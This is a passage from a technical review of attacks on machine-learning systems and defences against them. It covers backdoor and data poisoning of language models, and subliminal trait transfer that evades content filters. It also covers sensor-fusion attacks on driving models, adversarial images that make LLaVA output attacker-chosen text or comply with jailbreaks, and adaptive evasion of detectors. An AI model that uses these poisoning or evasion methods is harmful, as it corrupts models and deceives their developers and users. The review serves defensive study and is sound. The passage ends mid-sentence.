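Suppose a filter misses one poisoned document in a hundred. If the attacker plants 250 documents, two or three get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed. To get 250 through, the attacker has to plant 25,000. This makes the attack harder, but the number needed does not grow with the dataset, and 25,000 documents would still be only 0.016% of the largest model's data.

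How much filtering hinders an attacker depends on how they get text into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker using web comments would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 documents past the existing filters, which they consider feasible with automated posting. An extra filter that caught 99% of the documents that got past the existing ones would raise that to between 10 million and 100 million pages.

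This calculation assumes that the filter misses poisoned text at random. But many filters are public, so an attacker can test text against them and post only what passes. A filter that misses 1% of ordinary poisoned text may miss nearly all of the text chosen this way.

False positives matter less when filtering training data than in most uses of a detector. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's dataset has 260 million documents, and a filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard 2.6 million good ones to remove about 248 bad ones. That ratio would be unworkable if a person had to review every flagged document, but a pipeline that already discards most of the web can probably lose another 1% without much harm.

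Methods that look for a shared direction inside the network work less well. Spectral signatures, for example, weaken as the poisoned share of the data falls. If the share of examples is taken to equal the share of tokens, a trigger in 0.00016% of the data would have to shift the poisoned examples about 240 times as far as a trigger in 10% to stand out equally well.

Souly and colleagues put their poison straight into the training data, so their experiment shows how little poison is enough but doesn't test how much would get past a filter. Random tokens are about the easiest poison to filter out because they don't look like anything a person would write on purpose, and poison that reads like normal text is harder to catch.

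### Does the number hold for other attacks?

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. One of the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

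They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A developer who mixes a suspicious dataset with a trusted one may therefore get little protection from diluting it.

Models with 13 billion parameters are far smaller than frontier models, and Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they did not demonstrate a complete attack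 on a finished product.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem. The difficult part is getting a web page into the dataset at all, since an attacker who can guarantee that one page is included can make that page longer.

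Graf and colleagues extended this work to opinions. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included poison favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and tested which company the models preferred. When 0.001% of the tokens were poison, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, so the same share meant 20 times as much poison. The result fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the text, although larger models may also learn more from each example.

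Training the models to follow instructions removed most of the effect. In the largest model, an increase of 11.2 points fell to 2.3, and with a hundred times as much poison, an increase of 19.0 fell to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose. If this trend continues in larger models, post-training may protect them from this sort of poison better than any filter on the pretraining data, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use.

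Poison that only makes a model worse in general follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share of poison matters, so adding clean data helps.

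How much a filter reduces the damage depends on the exponent a. If the filter removes 99% of the poison, the damage falls to 0.01ᵃ of what it was. Halder and colleagues show that a smooth training objective would normally give a = 2, which would leave one ten-thousandth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so some other explanation is needed.

They suggest that it comes from rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. A strict cut-off on extreme examples discards that information, while a loose one gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is. In their simplified model, the chance of an example larger than t is t^(−q), and the exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples grows in step with the number of parameters, or 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful. For q = 2 these are 1/2 and 1, so the same filter would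 leave 10% or 1% of the damage. It is still a hypothesis that this model applies to real language models, but the problem it describes also occurs when an image filter deletes a rare dog breed along with the poison.

### Medical misinformation

False medical claims are a more worrying poison than gibberish because they can be fluent, on topic and similar to what is already on the web. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied them in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), they simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of them work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That is about six times the share that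 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly's largest model.

Standard benchmarks are a poor way to detect poisoned training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review article, points out that models corrupted by small amounts of medical misinformation can still do well on common benchmarks. This is probably because such attacks target selected topics, while a benchmark averages over many. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines. If a model has learned to get half of those ten wrong, its score drops by half a percentage point, which looks like noise.

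Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers instead of searching its training data for poison. They compared the answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press report on the study, this check could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

This approach can catch a false claim however it got into the model, which matters because the web has plenty of medical misinformation that no attacker planted. But it needs a trusted list of facts, which medicine has and most subjects lack. There is no such list for whether Citroen is better than Renault, for example. And if a model often gives harmful answers, missing one in ten still lets many through.

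### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that contains nothing related to it, which leaves a content filter with nothing to detect. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only completions made of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student often picked up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning.

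In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student shared a base model. When the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, the effect nearly vanished. Cloud's theoretical explanation also relies on a shared starting point, and a simple version with squared error shows why. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model plus a small change Δ in its parameters. On an input x, the two outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's moves the student's parameters in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

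Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever x is about, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's other behaviours too. The argument fails if the models started from different parameters, because their difference is then no longer a small Δ.

This condition restricts an attacker less than it might seem, because many developers fine-tune the same few open models. It is also not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did,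 typically by less than one point, although the largest increase was 61 points. Some transfer also occurred between different model families.

A shared base model makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, but a defender can't rule out transfer just because the base models differ.

One finding from these experiments is hopeful for data profiling. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In three Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. A defender who knew what number frequencies to expect from an unbiased model might notice the difference. But in four larger OLMo models the figure was only 5% to 36%, and in earlier work with instruction-tuned models, similar changes to the data removed most of the effect.

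Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the parameters, but their model had 160 million parameters and Nief's main model had 7 billion, so both may be right about the models they tested.

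If reading the training examples doesn't reveal which ones caused a behaviour, a defender can try to trace them. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that score each training example by how much its gradient pushes the model towards the unwanted answer. They tested preferences for three animals in each of three models. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well when a Qwen model was trained to prefer dogs. Training on the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. It worked less well for elephants in the same model. In one of the other models, scores for whole examples were close to useless, except for dogs.

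A different method did better in most cases. It looks for the few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. This requires access to other versions of the teacher, which a victim is unlikely to have. The gradient methods require the defender to know which behaviour to trace, such as an excessive preference for dogs, and identifying that behaviour is much of the work of detection.

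*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another approach, by Narang and colleagues, for cases where several datasets exist for the same task and only a minority carry a trait. The approach stops the model from expressing the trait but not from learning it from any one dataset.

### Language models as filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so it is practical for a developer to have a language model read every example. This works well against poison with recognisable content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini judge an older backdoor dataset in which the poisoned examples contained an odd trigger word. The model caught every poisoned example, with a false positive rate of 6%. A simple comparison of word frequencies also caught them all, with no false positives.

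They then built a harder attack by adapting subliminal learning to ordinary text. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. Next they deleted every answer that matched a list of about 100 patterns related to the target or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, such as one that gives a temperature as "59°".

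Students trained on this data still developed the preference, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. The table compares detection on this attack with detection on older ones. A "basic" filter had no information about the attack, while an "informed" one had details of the attack or a clean version of the same data.

| Dataset | Word-frequency filter flags | Language-model judge flags |
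|---|---|---|
| Older backdoor with a trigger word, basic | 100% of poison | 100% of poison |
| Text that induces a Hitler persona, informed | 100% of poison | 100% of poison |
| Poisoned text about Israeli dishes, informed | 0% of poison | 100% of poison |
| Phantom Transfer, basic | 4.1–5.1% of poison | 0.1–1.2% of poison |
| Phantom Transfer, informed | 4.3–5.4% of poison | 1.4–5.8% of poison |
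| Clean data, basic | 3.6% of good examples | 7.8% of good examples |

The last row shows how complete the failure was. The basic judge flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones.

The judge's scores are low partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model to delete everything it could recognise. That is fair for an adaptive attack. A different judge might do better, although the attack also survived filters that were not used to create it. Without a serious defence, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers after training on the pro-Reagan data. The figure was still 78% after spectral signatures and 64% after activation clustering. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced it to 24%, the best result for that target, but doing the same to the pro-UK data raised the attack success rate from 36% to 52%.

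Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poison left the preference for Reagan at 56%, though it removed the one for Stalin entirely.

Each poisoned answer may lean so slightly towards the target that only thousands of them together have an effect. If so, there are no individually bad examples for a filter to find when it checks them one at a time. Draganov and colleagues' tests with diluted data fit this explanation. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike in Souly's experiments.

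Phantom Transfer is less practical than the detection rates suggest, because its main datasets were 100% poison, so the attacker has to supply the whole dataset or a large part of it. Combining data from several independent suppliers would weaken the attack considerably, but would do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples. The fixed-number backdoors tested so far use trigger phrases and gibberish or harmful answers, which filters are good at finding. An attack that needed only a few hundred examples and left no visible sign in them would defeat both filtering and the use of several suppliers.

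For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest using information that current filters discard. A pipeline could separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find new material, all without having to recognise poison from the text itself.

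## Does training on several kinds of data make a model harder to fool?

Multimodal training is meant to protect a model by letting it rely on its other inputs when an attacker controls one. For example, a sticker on an obstacle changes its colours in a camera image but barely changes the readings from a lidar, which measures shape and distance. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), this defence assumes that the attacker can't reach every sensor at once, so there is always some way of combining the readings that gives the right answer. But a model that trains on several inputs won't necessarily learn to combine them that way.

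### How models combine their inputs

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the designs by the stage at which they combine their inputs. In early fusion, this happens before the model has detected anything. The model might add information from the camera image to each lidar point, or use separate networks to turn each input into a list of features that a further network processes together. Most recent driving models combine features, because this gives the best accuracy.

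In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the detectors' results. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, the two open-source driving systems that Cao and colleagues studied, do this with fixed rules. These rules are easier to debug than a neural network, and developers can replace one detector without retraining the others.

Attention-based fusion combines features with weights that the model calculates afresh for each scene. If v_i is one piece of information from a sensor and w_i its weight, the result is

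Σ w_i v_i, with the weights adding up to 1

A model of this kind could learn to give a corrupted input little weight. However, the weights depend on the inputs, so an attacker can look for changes that increase the corrupted input's weight.

The rule for combining scores matters even in a simple system. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and a separate model for each scores whether a pedestrian is ahead. The car brakes if the combined score is positive. With a pedestrian in the road, the camera scores 4, the lidar 2 and the radar 3. The average and the median are both 3, so the car brakes under either rule.

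Now an attacker changes the camera's score to −8. The average becomes

(−8 + 2 + 3) / 3 = −1

and the car drives on. The median of −8, 2 and 3 is 2, so a car that uses the median still brakes.

The average fails because one score can shift it by any amount. Here, any camera score below −5 changes the decision. The median of three scores can't fall below the lower of the two untouched ones, so no camera score can change the decision while the lidar and radar both detect the pedestrian. Limiting every score to between −4 and 4 would also work here, since the attacked average would be at least 0.33.

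But the median resists the attack only if the other two sensors agree. If the pedestrian is too far away for the lidar to detect, and the lidar scores −1, the attacked median is also −1. With only two sensors, the median is the same as the average. A car with a camera and a lidar could brake whenever either detects something, but an attacker could then stop the car by making one of them detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

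### Attacks on one input out of three

Vassilev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that having redundant information in several inputs does not necessarily protect a model against an attack on one of them. Combining inputs and training only on clean data did not seem to help.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on three tasks, each with three inputs. One model recognised actions in first-person kitchen videos from the frames, the motion and the sound. Another detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from a pair of cameras. A third used film reviewers' faces, voices and words to predict whether they liked a film. The attacks changed each image value by at most about 3% to 6% of its range, or replaced one word per sentence.

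The standard models combined the features of all three inputs and were trained on clean data. Their accuracy at recognising actions fell from 30.2% to zero whichever input Yang and colleagues attacked. Averaging the scores of three single-input models was no better, as accuracy fell from 27.6% to zero. This method averaged raw scores with no cap, which is also the weakness in the pedestrian example.

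On the kitchen and driving tasks, a model with three inputs did little better under attack than a model that had only the attacked input. The attacker did not need to know what the other inputs were, because attacks designed against a single-input model also worked on the combined one.

Yang and colleagues then built a fusion method that can leave an input out. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features of the three inputs and estimates the probability o_i that input i is the corrupted one, as well as the probability o₄ that none is. Four small fusion networks run side by side. Three of them each ignore one input, and the fourth uses everything. If e_i is the output of the network that ignores input i, and e₄ the output of the one that uses everything, the combined result is

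o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

If the odd-one-out network gives a 95% probability that someone has tampered with the camera image, 95% of the result comes from the network that doesn't use the camera. Training uses clean examples and examples with one input attacked. It doesn't change the networks that extract the features, so the driving task required training only about 3% of the parameters.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, or average precision for car detection. The last column shows the score of a model that never had the attacked input, which is roughly the best a fusion method could achieve by ignoring that input.

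| Task and attacked input | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust fusion, clean | Robust fusion, attacked | Without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, frames | 30.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 30.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 30.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.6 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
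| Cars, lidar depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, two-camera depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film opinions, voice | 79.8 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Film opinions, face | 79.8 | 51.2 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Film opinions, words | 79.8 | 39.5 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The method works best when the inputs contain much the same information. In the driving task, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input 94% to 98% of the time. In the kitchen task, it did so 73% to 89% of the time, probably because a video's sound contains less information about what the frames should show.

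These attacks were adaptive, but each used only ten optimisation steps, and a longer search might do more damage. They also changed only one input at a time, and only digitally. In the driving task, two of the three inputs come from cameras, so a physical patch on a car could corrupt both, leaving the lidar as the only uncorrupted input.

### Attacks on cameras and lidars

Many driving models use only a camera and a lidar. Cheng and colleagues attacked six of these models by adding patches to the camera images and leaving the lidar data unchanged. The camera is the less important sensor for this task, and lidar-only models are considerably more accurate than camera-only models. But an attacker can print a patch cheaply, whereas interfering with a lidar may require lasers.

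They tried two kinds of patch. One lay on the road and was meant to hide everything nearby. Its effect is measured by mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1 averaged over types of object. The other was attached to a single object, and its effect is measured by the change in the model's confidence that the object is there.

| Model | How it combines camera and lidar | Road patch: precision before and after | Object patch: confidence before and after |
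|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Attention | 0.758, 0.759 | 0.655, 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | Attention | 0.807, 0.808 | 0.658, 0.110 |
| UVTR | Features aligned in a 3D grid | 0.850, 0.862 | 0.894, 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Camera features added to lidar input | 0.724, 0.716 | 0.734, 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Features aligned in an overhead view | 0.886, 0.553 | 0.714, 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | Features aligned in an overhead view | 0.824, 0.353 | 0.712, 0.168 |
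| BEVFormer | Camera only | 0.519, 0.514 | 0.955, 0.095 |

The road patch badly affected the two models that align features in an overhead view. In BEVFusion-PKU, precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The attention-based models resisted the patch, but so did two fusion models without attention and the model without lidar. The object patch worked on every model, and among the fusion models it worked best on TransFusion, which uses attention.

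Adding lidar helped a little. The object patch reduced the fusion models' confidence by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only model. The lidar data still showed the object clearly, but it fell far short of overriding the camera data.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed real pedestrians with a printed patch in the scene, and the patch reduced average confidence from 0.672 to 0.217. They combined these photographs with matching lidar data from an existing dataset, so this was not a test on a moving car.

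A better fusion method might have stopped these attacks, because one sensor still had correct data. Cao and colleagues removed that possibility by attacking both sensors with one object. Changing the shape of a traffic cone changes both how it looks in an image and how it reflects laser light, so they used optimisation to find shapes that both detectors would miss, moving points on the surface by about 3.4 cm on average.

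The researchers tested the objects in 100 recorded driving scenes. The systems detected the normal versions in every scene, but both detectors missed the altered cone and an altered bench every time. Both missed an altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on which detectors the system used. When neither detector finds an object, no rule for merging their results can recover it. Random dents of about the same size fooled both detectors only 8% of the time.

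In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one. The researchers also 3D-printed small cones and placed them on a model road in front of a real camera and lidar. The system detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at two.

The attacker in these tests knew the detectors' parameters, but objects designed for one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. The attack targeted only a camera and a lidar, so a radar-based emergency brake might still stop the car. Adding a sensor helps only if the attacker can't optimise the same object to fool it too. Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences designed only for attacks on one input are unlikely to withstand simultaneous attacks on several.

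### Image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses two kinds of data differently. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned images brings the embedding of each image close to that of its own caption and pushes it away from the others, a method called contrastive learning. To classify an image x, the user writes a phrase t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class k with the highest similarity:

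cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

The phrases stay the same for every image, so they can't outvote a tampered one.

CLIP copes unusually well with natural changes in images. Carlini and Terzis (2021) report in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that it was the first method to show significant robustness on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes. They link this to training on noisy, uncurated web data, so the variety of the images may matter more than the presence of text.

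A model that copes well with unusual images can still fail on images deliberately altered to fool it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy was 87.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. When an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255, which people can't notice, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

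Learning from captions also creates a weakness that ordinary image classifiers mostly lack. Web images often contain writing that matches their captions, so CLIP learns to recognise written words. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that putting a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod. This attack needs no optimisation or knowledge of the model.

Many chatbots that accept images pass them through an image encoder like CLIP's, and the language model receives only the resulting features. An attacker who controls those features can therefore influence what the language model writes. By making invisible changes to images, Schlarmann and colleagues got LLaVA, an open model of this kind, to output the text they had chosen in all 150 attempts. Their six target texts included false claims about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a command to send an email.

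The attacks also transfer between models that share an encoder. Images designed to disrupt OpenFlamingo, another open model that uses CLIP, cut LLaVA's score for describing pictures from about 115 to 25.5, although the two have different language models.

### Robust image encoders

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, trains CLIP's image encoder this way, using labelled ImageNet pictures and the text embeddings of their classes. This tends to distort the embeddings of images outside those classes.

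Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method called FARE that uses neither labels nor text. For each image x, it finds the altered image z, within the limit ε, whose embedding is furthest from the one the original CLIP gives x. It then trains the new encoder φ to reduce that distance:

max ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

Clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing product without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing power needed to train CLIP.

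The table shows average accuracy on the 13 datasets.

| Encoder | Clean images | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The stronger version of FARE lowers clean accuracy by 12 percentage points, and an attacker still succeeds on many images. The drop is much larger on satellite images, where clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

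The results were better against attempts to control LLaVA's output, probably because forcing a model to write an exact sentence is harder than making it give any wrong answer. With encoders trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at either attack size. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images still fell from 68.3% to 30.5% under the larger attack, compared with a fall from 74.5% to zero with the original CLIP.

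The number of optimisation steps affects the results of such tests. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for the attacks on LLaVA's output, and found that attacks with 500 steps were much less successful.

Robust encoders also made it harder to use images as jailbreaks. With its original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful prompts when the image was clean and 36 when the image had larger changes, up to 64/255. With FARE, the same changes raised the number only from 13 to 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

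Later methods have improved modestly on these figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports an average gain of 2% over earlier methods under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), the best new version averaged 43.9% under AutoAttack on 15 datasets, compared with 37.6% for TeCoA and 37.2% for FARE.

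Robustness also tends to fall quickly as the attacker makes larger changes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that doubling the limit on pixel changes from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced TeCoA's accuracy from 17.7% to 4.1%. Schlarmann's TeCoA encoders did much better at the same limits, so results from papers with different models, datasets and training are hard to compare. Tests that limit how much each pixel can change also don't measure robustness to a label stuck on an apple, which changes a few areas of the image a lot.

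*Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes much of the lost clean accuracy to light fine-tuning and instead uses adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining. It reports large gains in robustness while keeping CLIP's ability to classify new kinds of images. Training this way must take far more compute than FARE's 0.2%, so it mainly suits organisations that train their own encoders.

Protecting only the image encoder leaves the text encoder exposed. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained both to resist attacks, and the robust text encoders raised accuracy on attacked text by more than 9.9 percentage points in every test.

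### Poisoned captions

In data from the web, whoever posts an image usually writes its caption too. An attacker can therefore make the caption match a tampered image, which removes the contradiction that an accurate caption could in principle provide during training.

Carlini and Terzis poisoned CLIP-type models by pairing images with captions that described something else. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, they made the model put one chosen image into a chosen class in 40% of attempts. With 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, they created a backdoor that worked on any image with a small patch and succeeded about 50% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data on average. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean images.

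A larger dataset gave some protection in these tests. When the researchers used 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, the same share as before, the attack on a single image succeeded only 20% of the time. This was half the earlier success rate, despite five times as many poisoned pairs. The two datasets also differed in content, so size may not be the only reason. In Souly's language-model experiments, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed with the size of the dataset.

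Having two encoders creates a small obstacle for the attacker, because the model can fit a false image-caption pair by changing how it encodes the caption and leave the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis got round this by pairing the image with varied captions, since it is easier to change one image's embedding than those of many captions.

The backdoor leaves a trace in the poisoned model's embeddings. Pairs of images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) therefore calls for defences that examine embeddings, since contrastive training has no class labels to check.

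Developers can also try to repair a poisoned model. CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes the model on clean captioned images while also training the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone. This separate training is meant to break the false link between the trigger and the attacker's captions. Verma and colleagues later found that CleanCLIP works poorly on models whose original training used a stronger objective. It also needs a trustworthy set of captioned images.

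### Which condition provides the protection?

Where several inputs did protect a model, the fusion method could exclude the corrupted one. Yang and colleagues compared their odd-one-out method with two earlier ones that they also trained on attacked examples. The first joined the features of all the inputs, much like the standard model, and scored 4% to 9% on car detection under attack. The second learned to scale each input up or down and scored 42% to 57%. The odd-one-out method scored 85% to 90%. Training on attacked examples was not enough without a suitable way of combining the inputs.

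The inputs must also be independent, meaning that one action by the attacker can't corrupt most of them. Neither the median nor the odd-one-out method would detect Cao's traffic cone, because the camera and the lidar agree that nothing is there. Captioned images from a single web page fail this condition too. Captions that the developer writes or checks would meet it better, but developers use web data to avoid that work.

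For a model that receives only an image, the protection comes from adversarial training. FARE, which does not use text, is about as robust as TeCoA, which does. Text may still improve adversarial training, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes guiding it with better image descriptions. But a model trained on captions without adversarial training is likely to perform like the original CLIP, whose performance fell to zero when images were changed invisibly.

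## Can monitoring a model in use catch attacks as they happen?

Unlike adversarial training, which is meant to make a model withstand an attack, behaviour monitoring is meant only to detect it. A monitor can examine single inputs, series of queries, the model's internal activity, or its outputs and accuracy over time.

### How many alerts are real?

Attacks are rare in most services, so false positives limit what any monitor can do. Suppose a service receives one million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it produces

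0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to check a day's alerts.

Better detection hardly changes this, since catching every attack would add only five true alerts. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. A rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in six would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alert for every 10,500 harmless queries.

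A monitor that blocks queries automatically doesn't need reviewers, but at a false positive rate of 1% it would refuse 10,000 out of a million harmless queries a day.

The operator can also add up alerts by account. At a 1% false positive rate, a harmless user who sends 200 queries would set off about two alerts. An attacker who sends 200 would set off about 100, even if the monitor caught only half of them, so the operator could investigate only accounts with more than 20 alerts. This works less well in practice because some harmless users set off more false positives than others. A chemistry teacher, for example, may set off a chemical weapons filter every day. Adding up alerts also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one query.

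### Screening single inputs

The first detectors of evasion attacks relied on the assumption that manipulated images differ statistically from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors. Some used a second neural network to identify manipulated images, and others used statistical tests or compared the model's behaviour on blurred or randomised inputs.

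Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong standard attack from someone who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors, by Gong and colleagues, caught 98% of manipulated pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, meaning "manipulated". If Z_F(x)_j is the classifier's score for class j, and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm, the score of the extra class is

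(Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

If the classifier's scores are positive, this score is the highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. The attacker then runs an ordinary evasion attack on the merged function, targeting any of the original classes. An image that reaches the chosen class has both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

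An attacker who lacks the detector's parameters can train a substitute detector and attack that instead.

The false positives were a problem even without an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, Gong's detector and a similar one by Grosse and colleagues caught 70% of the attacks only at a false positive rate of 40%. With a million queries a day, that rate would produce about 400,000 false alerts. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

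### Screening for backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger usually works whatever else is in the picture, and *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to check images as they arrive. The monitor makes several copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different image, and runs them all through the model. If the incoming image contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's chosen class, whereas its predictions for an ordinary image vary because the blending obscures parts of it.

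The monitor measures this variation with entropy. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i, the entropy of one prediction is

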